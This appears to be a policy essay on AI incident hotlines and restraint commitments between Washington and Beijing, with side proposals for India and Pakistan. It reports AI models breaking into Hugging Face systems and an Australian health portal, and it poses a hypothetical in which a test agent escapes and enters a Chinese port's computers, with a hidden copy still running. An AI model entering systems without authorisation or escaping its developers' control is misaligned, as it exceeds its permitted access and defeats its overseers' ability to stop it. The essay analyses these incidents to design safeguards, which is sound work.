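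Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the break-in to an autonomous AI system and said the company was still assessing the damage. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was and had gone to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

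OpenAI recognised the incident as its own on 20 July. It asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility the next day, and Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed there had been no malicious intent.

Both companies are American, so no government had to warn a rival. If the victim had been Chinese, a channel only for warnings from the source would have carried nothing for about a week after the attack peaked. The victim knew about the break-in first, and the two companies identified the source by comparing technical details. So an incident channel should also let a government that has found an intrusion ask whether the other country recognises it.

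The case also shows a problem with measuring incidents by harm. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as an event that endangers life or property and requires "an urgent large-scale response". Hugging Face found unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and some credentials, which might not have met that definition or the American test of a threat to national security. Yet if China had found an American AI agent in a company's servers during a military standoff, it would have wanted an explanation immediately.

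A better trigger would be an act that the sender can recognise early. A government would give notice whenever it learned that an AI system under test or in official use in its country had entered computers in the other country without permission, even if nobody yet knew the damage. Gomez and Machado give a reason to prefer such a trigger in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, where they argue that thresholds work in practice only if it is clear what data each party has at each stage of an incident.

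This rule would produce more notices, since Biddle reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins at other companies during internal tests in 2026. The channel could handle a few of those a year, and they would give staff on both sides practice, but notices about every criminal who used an AI tool would overwhelm it. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, thinks misuse by non-state groups is the most promising area for early cooperation. The regular dialogue could handle most such cases, leaving the urgent line for attacks in progress on services such as power or hospitals. The rule would exclude deliberate spying, which neither government would report anyway.

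### Voluntary or required

Elmgren and Koh want notice to be voluntary, and avoid the word "reporting" because it sounds like regulation. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, also sees the channel as a voluntary confidence-building measure. A voluntary channel is easier to agree on, and neither government could accuse the other of breaking a treaty.

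The historical record supports making incident reports a duty. India had no clear duty to report its stray BrahMos missile and is not known to have warned Pakistan. Russia, by contrast, was obliged to give notice of missile launches and kept doing so even after it suspended New START.

A duty to report incidents could help even if it were not legally binding. If the two governments agreed that they "will" report unauthorised entry by an AI system and "may" report anything else, each could order its duty officers to report unauthorised entry without further approval. An official who wanted to stop a notice would then have to intervene. The same is true of India and Pakistan's exchange of nuclear lists.

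### Getting the facts from companies

OpenAI told an Australian government agency on 10 September 2026 that one of its models had entered a restricted statistics portal on 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported that Australia's prime minister complained that the company had taken too long. Emails and texts later showed delays within the Australian government too, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Even the government of a US ally can therefore wait nearly three months for a warning from an American company.

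Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, concludes that a channel modelled on the risk reduction centres is pointless unless governments also regulate the AI companies that have the information. She also worries that a channel between states would distract attention from developers' responsibility for their own failures. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

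Elmgren and Koh would open the channel before a mature reporting system exists, because building one could take too long. They are right that a channel with patchy information is still worth having, since Washington could pass on what it knew and answer Chinese questions. But Al-Sayed has identified the part most likely to fail. A short national rule would help by requiring a company to call a government duty desk within a few hours of finding that its AI system has entered someone else's network, and allowing it to send the explanation later. The rule would not help with incidents a company had missed, so better monitoring inside the companies matters just as much.

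### The message and the reply

A fixed form saves time, and officials can agree on the translation of its terms in advance. Al-Sayed thinks designing short, standard messages would also make both governments consider technical and organisational problems they might otherwise postpone. Jiang suggests describing an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The form should also have room for plain text, since the 1967 hotline messages dealt with events that no designer of a form would have foreseen.

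The channel should also make corrections easy. Hugging Face later had to correct the attack's reported duration and part of what it had said about third parties, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Even an honest government will get details wrong at first, so each message should separate what the sender knows from what it suspects and give a time for the next update.

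The recipient should reply in two parts. Within about half an hour, the duty officer should confirm receipt and say which military and technical offices have the message. This confirmation needs no political decision and does not imply that the recipient accepts the sender's claims. Within a few hours, the recipient's engineers should say whether they can see the intrusion, whether it is continuing, and what they need to know. The reply need not include a promise not to retaliate, because officials might then refuse to answer until their leaders had decided whether to make one.

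### Routine traffic, drills and suspended talks

An AI incident channel could be kept in regular use between crises. The Cold War hotline carried a test message every hour, and the Indian and Pakistani armies talk every Tuesday. Elmgren and Koh also want regular non-emergency exchanges, and ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* proposes starting with a working group that shares information in ways that require little from either side. A daily test and a monthly summary of publicly known AI incidents would reveal almost nothing. The notices of training runs that Ruhl proposes would create more traffic but reveal much more.

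India did not call about the BrahMos missile despite routine contact, so the two governments should also rehearse admitting embarrassing failures. Twice a year, one side could send a clearly marked exercise message admitting an imaginary one. The officials who would have to approve a real message should take part, because a drill with only the operators would repeat the weakness of the hotline before 1967.

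Both governments will probably want to cancel meetings with each other as a gesture at some point, like China did in 2022. The agreement should let either side postpone the dialogue, but require both to keep the line open, test it daily and acknowledge each other's messages.

If the AI notification channel exists only under the rules of Godek and Elmgren's forum, suspending the forum may also suspend the channel. The channel should therefore have its own agreement, as the 1988 launch notices do, even if the forum writes the channel's procedures and reviews its mistakes.

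### A break-in during a Taiwan standoff

Suppose Chinese forces are exercising around Taiwan and an American carrier group is approaching. An AI agent under test at an American company escapes and enters the computers of a port operator in Fujian, the Chinese province facing the island. The port also handles military supplies. If the channel works well, the exchange might go like this.

| Hours after the break-in | What should happen | How it could fail |
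|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent enters the port's computers | Chinese cyber defences strike back automatically |
| 3 | The company notices and stops the agent | The company does not notice for days |
| 5 | The company calls CAISI | Its lawyers want a full investigation first |
| 7 | The State Department sends the first message | Officials fear that an admission will look weak during the standoff |
| 7.5 | The Chinese duty officer confirms receipt and alerts the military | Nobody may reply without the leadership's approval |
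| 10 | Chinese engineers send the full reply | Their evidence contradicts the American message |
| 12 | The Americans send a correction | They cannot explain the contradiction |

The first message might contain this:

| Part of the form | Content |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent under test at an American company entered computers at a port in Fujian |
| Cause | Unauthorised and apparently accidental; the investigation continues |
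| Times | The agent entered at hour 0, and the company stopped it at hour 3 |
| Known effects | The agent copied some files; the company has found no sign that it changed any port equipment |
| Help for the victim | The network addresses the agent used, and the accounts it entered |
| Still unknown | Whether another copy of the agent is running |
| Next steps | An update by hour 12; an engineer is available now to answer questions |

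The message omits the name and design of the model, what the company was testing, and anything about Taiwan. It contains no request that China delay a military decision, because that would look like an attempt to gain time. It also leaves out any assurance that no other American is inside the port's network, because the duty officer may not know whether an American intelligence agency is there, and one false assurance could discredit the rest of the message.

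The Chinese engineers reply that the addresses match their records, but that one of them was still active at hour 4, an hour after the company supposedly stopped the agent. They ask whether the company controls that address. This is the most dangerous point in the exchange, because Chinese commanders could reasonably conclude that the warning was a cover story. The Americans might find that a second copy of the agent was running on a rented server, or that a real spy was using the same weakness to get in. If it was a copy, the Americans can stop it, tell the Chinese engineers when they did, and let them check that the activity has ended.

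The exchange could still fail after that. The engineers might believe the explanation but never get it to the regional commander, or Chinese leaders might believe it and still use the intrusion to justify something they already wanted to do. The channel can help leaders who are unsure what happened, but it cannot stop those who want to escalate.

### Deception, secrets and silence

An attacker could send the same warning as an honest government. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially think there is a 70 percent chance that the break-in is an attack. They expect the United States to send a warning after 60 percent of real accidents, and a false one in 20 percent of attacks. Once a warning arrives, the chance of an attack is

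(0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.44

The warning helps, but it leaves plenty of doubt. If it also contains details that let the Chinese engineers expel the agent, an attacker would be much less likely to send it. Suppose such a message would follow only 2 percent of attacks but 60 percent of accidents. The chance that the intrusion was an attack then falls to about 7 percent. An attacker might sacrifice a minor intrusion to hide a more important one, so China should keep searching its networks and need not lower its military alert. The channel is still useful if the recipient only half believes a message and spends a few more hours checking.

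A warning gives away some intelligence. It confirms what an American AI system can do, although the victim has evidence of that on its own servers. Naming the weakness the agent used would help the port repair its network, but China could then exploit the same weakness elsewhere. The sender could therefore give the addresses and affected accounts first, and describe the weakness once the software's maker had a patch ready. The reply also reveals which parts of the intrusion the Chinese engineers could detect. Each side can limit its answer to the addresses the other has named.

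Either government could also withhold warnings as a punishment, but this would be risky. With the same invented numbers, China's estimate of the chance of an attack would rise from 70 to about 82 percent if no warning arrived, so an American government that withheld one would make its own accident look more like an attack. The estimate would rise by the same amount if no warning came because a company had failed to notice the accident. The two governments should therefore agree in advance that silence may mean ignorance, and that the affected country can ask about the incident.

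A government might instead demand concessions in return for taking part. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection against this is for both governments to feel roughly the same need for the channel, and they see signs of this in Xi's repeated warnings about losing control of technology and in Washington's closer attention to advanced models. That shared need may not last through a confrontation over Taiwan. An agreement can't force an angry government to answer, but if it requires confirmation within half an hour, the other side will at least know quickly that it must try another route.

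## How AI restraint commitments could be built to hold

A restraint commitment requires a government to give up an option, possibly just when its commanders most want to use it, while an incident alert only requires it to admit a failure. The main candidates for AI are promises to keep people in charge of major military decisions, to follow rules when uncrewed ships and aircraft meet, to leave listed data centres alone, and to share testing methods or limit the training of new models.

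### Human decisions about nuclear weapons and major operations

The United States and China have made versions of this promise in Lima and Shenzhen. Nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

By letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons, a government would usually gain only a few minutes and would risk destroying itself because of a software fault. A government that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders before they can respond might still want a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre recount in *AI and International Stability* (2021), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), that the head of the Pentagon's AI centre rejected the idea in 2019.

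Speed matters more in conventional war. Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, wondered how the United States would respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, even bad ones. But leaders rarely start a major operation in seconds, so requiring human approval would cause almost no delay, whereas an air defence crew facing a swarm of drones has much less time.

The other side could hardly detect a breach of either promise, because a missile looks the same whoever ordered the launch. Even when a human does approve a launch, the approval may mean little. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a collection of American and Chinese views introduced by Melanie Sisson, Sun Chenghao warns that the human role in many such systems is only formal approval or symbolic oversight.

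The wording should therefore describe what the person does. It might replace "a human being involved" with a requirement that a named commander review the target, the expected harm and the main reasons for doubt before ordering the operation, and be able to cancel it for as long as that is technically possible. Each military could keep a record of these decisions. The rival would not see the records during a crisis, but an officer who had to sign one would find it harder to approve a machine's plan in ten seconds.

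"Major" also needs a definition. It could cover any first use of force against the other country's territory, ships, aircraft or satellites. That would include a small strike that might start a war, and exclude most decisions within a war already under way.

In the same collection, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, proposes a pledge that would apply less of the time but cover smaller weapons. In peacetime and in routine encounters between American and Chinese forces, a person would have to authorise any use of weapons, including by AI-enabled craft. Neither side would lose much by keeping this promise, since neither wants a drone to start a war. The word "routine" is a weakness, because in a standoff either government could say that encounters were no longer routine. The pledge should therefore last until one side has deliberately opened fire.

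Kahl would also add to the Lima statement a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other side's nuclear command systems. Forbidding all such interference would be simpler, because a victim that found an intruder would not have to prove that AI was responsible. Even that rule would be hard to apply, because nuclear and conventional forces may share satellites, and a government planning to disarm its enemy would have a strong reason to break the rule.

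### Rules for ships and aircraft without crews

Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled partly on the 1972 naval agreement. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other countries' forces. Under it, countries could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and officers could consult about incidents, perhaps over a hotline.

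This promise is easier to check than the one about human decisions, because a rival can watch what a drone does without seeing its code. It should therefore regulate distance, speed and approach, whether a person or software is steering. If the rules applied only to "autonomous" craft, each side would have to work out whether a person on shore had been in control.

The 1972 agreement left captains to judge what "well clear" meant, but a program has to be given a number, or at least a formula. For uncrewed craft, Washington and Beijing would therefore have to agree on a fixed distance, which the American and Soviet navies never did.

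Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a military would hurt itself by breaking. One example from the laws of war is the duty to accept surrender, since enemies who cannot surrender will fight to the end. For drones, they suggest that each country announce that its craft will return fire but never shoot first, which would prevent any shooting if everyone followed the rule.

The rule works only if the machines recognise an attack correctly. Suppose two fleets have 100 armed drones between them, and each drone has a one in a thousand chance per day of mistaking something harmless for an attack. Over a ten-day standoff, the chance of at least one false alarm is

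1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

These numbers are invented, but a large fleet of very reliable machines can still be unreliable as a whole. Under a safer rule, a drone that detects an apparent attack on itself would withdraw and report it, unless a person authorised it to fire. The drone's owner can accept the risk of holding fire more easily than the captain of a crewed ship can, because the drone has no crew who could be killed.

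A government might gain from breaking the rules. It could use drones to harass a rival's ships without risking its own sailors, then blame the software. The agreement should make each government responsible for what its craft do, whatever the cause. Horowitz and Scharre also recall that the old law on attacking merchant ships required submarines to surface, which exposed them to attack, and that navies abandoned the rule in wartime. Engineers should check whether a drone can obey each proposed rule without becoming an easy target.

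Two of their other ideas are less promising. Governments could mark craft to show how autonomous they are, but a machine may change modes during a mission, and a misunderstood mark could be worse than none. A mark that means only "no crew aboard" would be easier to understand and check. Governments could also keep autonomous craft out of certain areas, but the most dangerous areas are often disputed, so agreeing to stay away might look like giving up a claim. A clause saying that the rule does not affect territorial claims would help a little.

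More recent proposals put more weight on notifying the other side. Kahl proposes that the two militaries tell each other in advance about peacetime exercises with AI-enabled forces such as drone swarms, and share safety lessons afterwards. Sun would add notice of deployments, reports after operations and joint crisis simulations. Senior Colonel Zhou Bo of China's armed forces recommended confidence-building measures on military AI in 2020, citing the 1972 agreement. But CNAS notes that American and Chinese forces kept having dangerous encounters after their governments signed agreements on air and sea safety in 1998 and 2014. A new agreement needs regular reviews where officers discuss specific incidents.

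### Leaving data centres alone

Two governments could exchange lists of AI data centres every year and agree not to attack them, as India and Pakistan do for nuclear facilities under their 1988 agreement. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have proposed this. The closest proposals concern other targets in South Asia. India has repeatedly suggested extending the agreement to civilian and economic targets, and Pakistan has always refused, according to NTI's *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*. Toby Dalton argued in the Stimson Center's *Modernize the South Asia Nuclear Facility "Non-Attack" Agreement* that widening the agreement could set a precedent for protecting other kinds of critical facilities.

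Recent wars show how strong the temptation to attack data centres is. CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 such attacks by 17 October 2026. In March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones disabled three belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, disrupting email, payments and navigation across the country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes both cases and says Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on its own data centres.

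The gain from breaking a restraint commitment is large and already familiar to military planners. In *Targeting Data Centers As An Effective Tool Of War*, O'Brien (2026) expects governments to treat data centres as legitimate targets from now on, and to attack them even in conflicts short of war. A peacetime promise between Washington and Beijing would have to overcome that expectation.

A promise by each government to leave the other's largest data centres alone would also conflict with an influential theory of deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by means ranging from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. The paper calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and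 suggests that the fear of sabotage could discourage a reckless race. Governments that made the promise would be giving up that threat.

In August 2026, a report by Jacob Stokes of CNAS urged Washington to rehearse how and when it might intervene to stop China from developing artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) first. At an event in September, he discussed options that included strikes on Chinese data centres, though he acknowledged that these could lead to full-scale war. The defence analyst William Hartung called such an attack extremely reckless. Hu Xijin, a former editor of China's Global Times, wrote that Beijing should treat one as a declaration of war and retaliate against American bases, data centres and even the American mainland. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞 reported the exchange in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項 胡錫進警告* (2026).

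Hendrycks and his co-authors have a reasonable answer to someone who simply says that sabotage is dangerous, since a race without it might be dangerous too. Their argument is weakest in a crisis. Let L be what a government would lose if its rival gained a lasting lead in AI, q the chance of that happening if nobody intervenes, C the cost of a war, and w the chance that war will come anyway. If an attack would certainly prevent the lead but also certainly start a war, attacking looks worthwhile when

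q × L > (1 − w) × C

If L is 100 and C is 60, a government at peace, with w near 0, would attack only if it thought the chance of a lasting lead was above 60 percent. If a crisis has already made war 50 percent likely, the threshold falls to 30 percent. Attacking the rival's AI project becomes more attractive, even though the project has not changed, because the attacker expects to suffer much of the harm anyway. A threat meant to slow an AI race could therefore make a dispute over Taiwan more dangerous.

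The two ideas are partly compatible. Hendrycks and his co-authors would direct sabotage at destabilising projects and spare data centres that run consumer services, so governments could list only sites that support hospitals, payments and other civilian services. But the same building may also be used to train AI models, as two of the Yandex sites were. An attacker might also treat any site missing from the list as a legitimate target.

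A modest version therefore looks most realistic, in which the two governments promise not to physically attack listed civilian sites, since each could easily see a breach. Listing the sites would reveal little, because data centres are large and cannot move. The governments would have to say whether the promise covered American companies' data centres in third countries, which both Iran's attacks and Hu's threat involved. Leaving covert sabotage to other rules would be a serious gap, but a ban on it would be much harder to check.

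### Shared tests and limits on training

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which research carries acceptable risk when rivals share it. It assesses four areas of research against four dangers: the work might make AI more capable in general, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a hidden weakness.

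| Area | What governments might share | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Ways to check a claim about an AI system or its computers | Inspectors learn about the site, or one side builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols | Safety procedures and a common definition of an incident | A government shapes the standard to suit itself |
| Infrastructure | Computers and software for safety research | The rival uses them to build stronger AI |
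| Evaluations | Tests of what a model can do | Some tests involve secrets about weapons |

They judge verification and protocols to be easier than the other two, but don't rule any of them out. Verification can reveal relatively little because it may only confirm something the other side has already declared. For instance, finding out what data trained a model requires exploring the model, while verifying a claim that a particular set of data trained it requires only a yes or no.

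Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024), in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, are more willing to exchange test results. They argue that a government would be more believable when blaming an accident on a system's weakness if it had already disclosed that weakness. This would help an incident channel, but the rival might exploit the weakness first. Kahl's compromise is to exchange testing principles and document the process without sharing code. CNAS points out that better testing could also make a rival's weapons more effective.

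Rivals have accepted that kind of drawback before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. Shared methods also help in a crisis because neither government can take back what the other's engineers have learned. If the meetings stop, both sides can still use the same tests and definitions.

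A limit on training is much more demanding. A government that secretly trained a stronger model might gain a lasting lead, or believe that it would. But cheating would help little in a four-day crisis, because training a frontier model normally takes weeks or months. The limit would be more likely to fail during prolonged hostility, when each side had time to benefit from cheating and did not expect relations to improve.

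### Checking without visits

Inspectors would probably have to leave in a serious crisis, or would find the gates closed. Some forms of checking could continue.

| Method | What it could show in a crisis | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | New buildings, cooling equipment and bomb damage | What the chips are computing, and training divided among many sites |
| Watching ships and aircraft | Whether a drone kept its distance | Whether a person was controlling it |
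| Sealed devices on AI chips | Roughly how much computing a declared site did | Undeclared sites, and possibly a hidden way to falsify the reading |
| Records of chip sales and shipments | How much computing power a country might have | Smuggled chips, and how their owners use them |
| Documents each side sends | Who approved an operation, or which tests a model passed | Forged or incomplete records |

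The first two are the most dependable because they need no permission from the other side, but they show the least about AI itself. Sealed devices could show more, and some designs would work without revealing the details of the chip. Bucknall and colleagues say the technology is still at an early stage and must resist tampering. To guard against a hidden weakness, they suggest developing it openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

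If a monitoring device stopped reporting during a crisis, the cause could be a power cut, a cyberattack, a decision to hide the site's activity from a possible attacker, or cheating. The parties should agree beforehand to ask about a missing report and wait a few days before calling it a breach. They could also report monthly totals several weeks late. An enemy choosing targets would learn less from old totals, but a forbidden training run that lasted for months would still show up.

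No method in the table could prove that a human made a decision, so a promise about human control would have to depend mostly on each side's own interest in keeping it.

### Proposals for India and Pakistan

Khan argues that India and Pakistan could reduce the risks of AI without a broad arms control agreement or much trust. She proposes that both publicly reaffirm human control over nuclear launches, avoid cyber operations against infrastructure close to nuclear command systems, and set up a dedicated channel for drone incidents. Each military would also adopt a "pause-and-verify" rule, requiring automated air defences to get a second confirmation before adding targets during an unclear alert.

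The nuclear reaffirmation is probably the easiest of these to get, but the pause rule would be more useful. Neither side could see whether the other was following the rule, but each has a good reason to pause even without an agreement, because acting on a false alarm could start an unwanted fight. In a real attack, a pause might let drones through, so the rule should still let crews shoot at whatever directly threatens them.

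The drone channel would fill a gap in the existing agreements. But discussing drone incidents on the two armies' weekly calls, and requiring both armies to answer questions about them at any time, would probably work better than a new hotline that nobody used between crises.

South Asian Voices has published a more ambitious plan that includes a code of conduct for military AI, incident reporting, risk reduction centres, training programmes and unofficial talks between experts. The article acknowledges obstacles including mistrust, unequal technical ability and the difficulty of defining an incident. The plan's breadth is another problem, as it was for the Lahore memorandum. As for India's idea of protecting economic targets, the two governments could put any promise about data centres in a separate agreement, so that a dispute over it would not endanger the nuclear one.

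### Clauses for a bad year

New START's inspections, data exchanges and limits ended at different times, so negotiators of an AI agreement should settle in advance what happens when one part fails. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a right to suspend a treaty normally applies to the whole treaty unless the text provides otherwise. The American and Chinese AI commitments are not treaties, but the two governments could use a short written understanding to specify which commitments continue if one fails.

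| Purpose | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Separable parts | "Each part of this understanding stands alone. The failure of one part does not affect the others." |
| Suspension of one part | "A party may suspend only the part that the other has broken, after 14 days' written notice with reasons." |
| Armed conflict | "The promises on nuclear decisions and listed sites continue during armed conflict between the parties." |
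| Automatic resumption | "A suspension ends after 60 days unless the party renews it in writing." |
| No linkage | "Neither party will suspend any part because of a dispute about another subject." |

The clause on armed conflict should cover only promises that make sense in a war. Rules for routine encounters at sea would lapse, and exercise notices might too. Lawyers disagree about which treaties continue during fighting, so a sentence in the agreement would settle more than a general doctrine could. The Geneva Conventions are a precedent, since a state that renounces one of them during a conflict remains bound by it until peace.

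If a suspension expired automatically after 60 days, officials would resume sharing data unless a leader ordered them not to. India set no end date when it put the Indus treaty in abeyance, so sharing data again would require a political decision that might look like a retreat. An angry government could keep renewing a 60-day suspension, and it might enjoy doing so in public, so renewals should be confidential.

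The clause against linkage is the weakest, because a government that wants to apply pressure can always claim that the other side broke the agreement. India suspended the Indus treaty even though its text did not allow this. The clause would still give officials an argument to use inside their own government, like the one an American legal adviser made when the Navy considered postponing the naval review in 1980. It would also fit what Washington has said so far. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Bessent presented the Shenzhen understanding as separate from the two countries' competition over AI.

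The agreement should include something visible that leaders can cancel without much harm, such as expert visits or a joint simulation, just as American naval officers could refuse Soviet hospitality in 1980. If every part were hard to suspend, a government under pressure to punish its rival might abandon the whole agreement.
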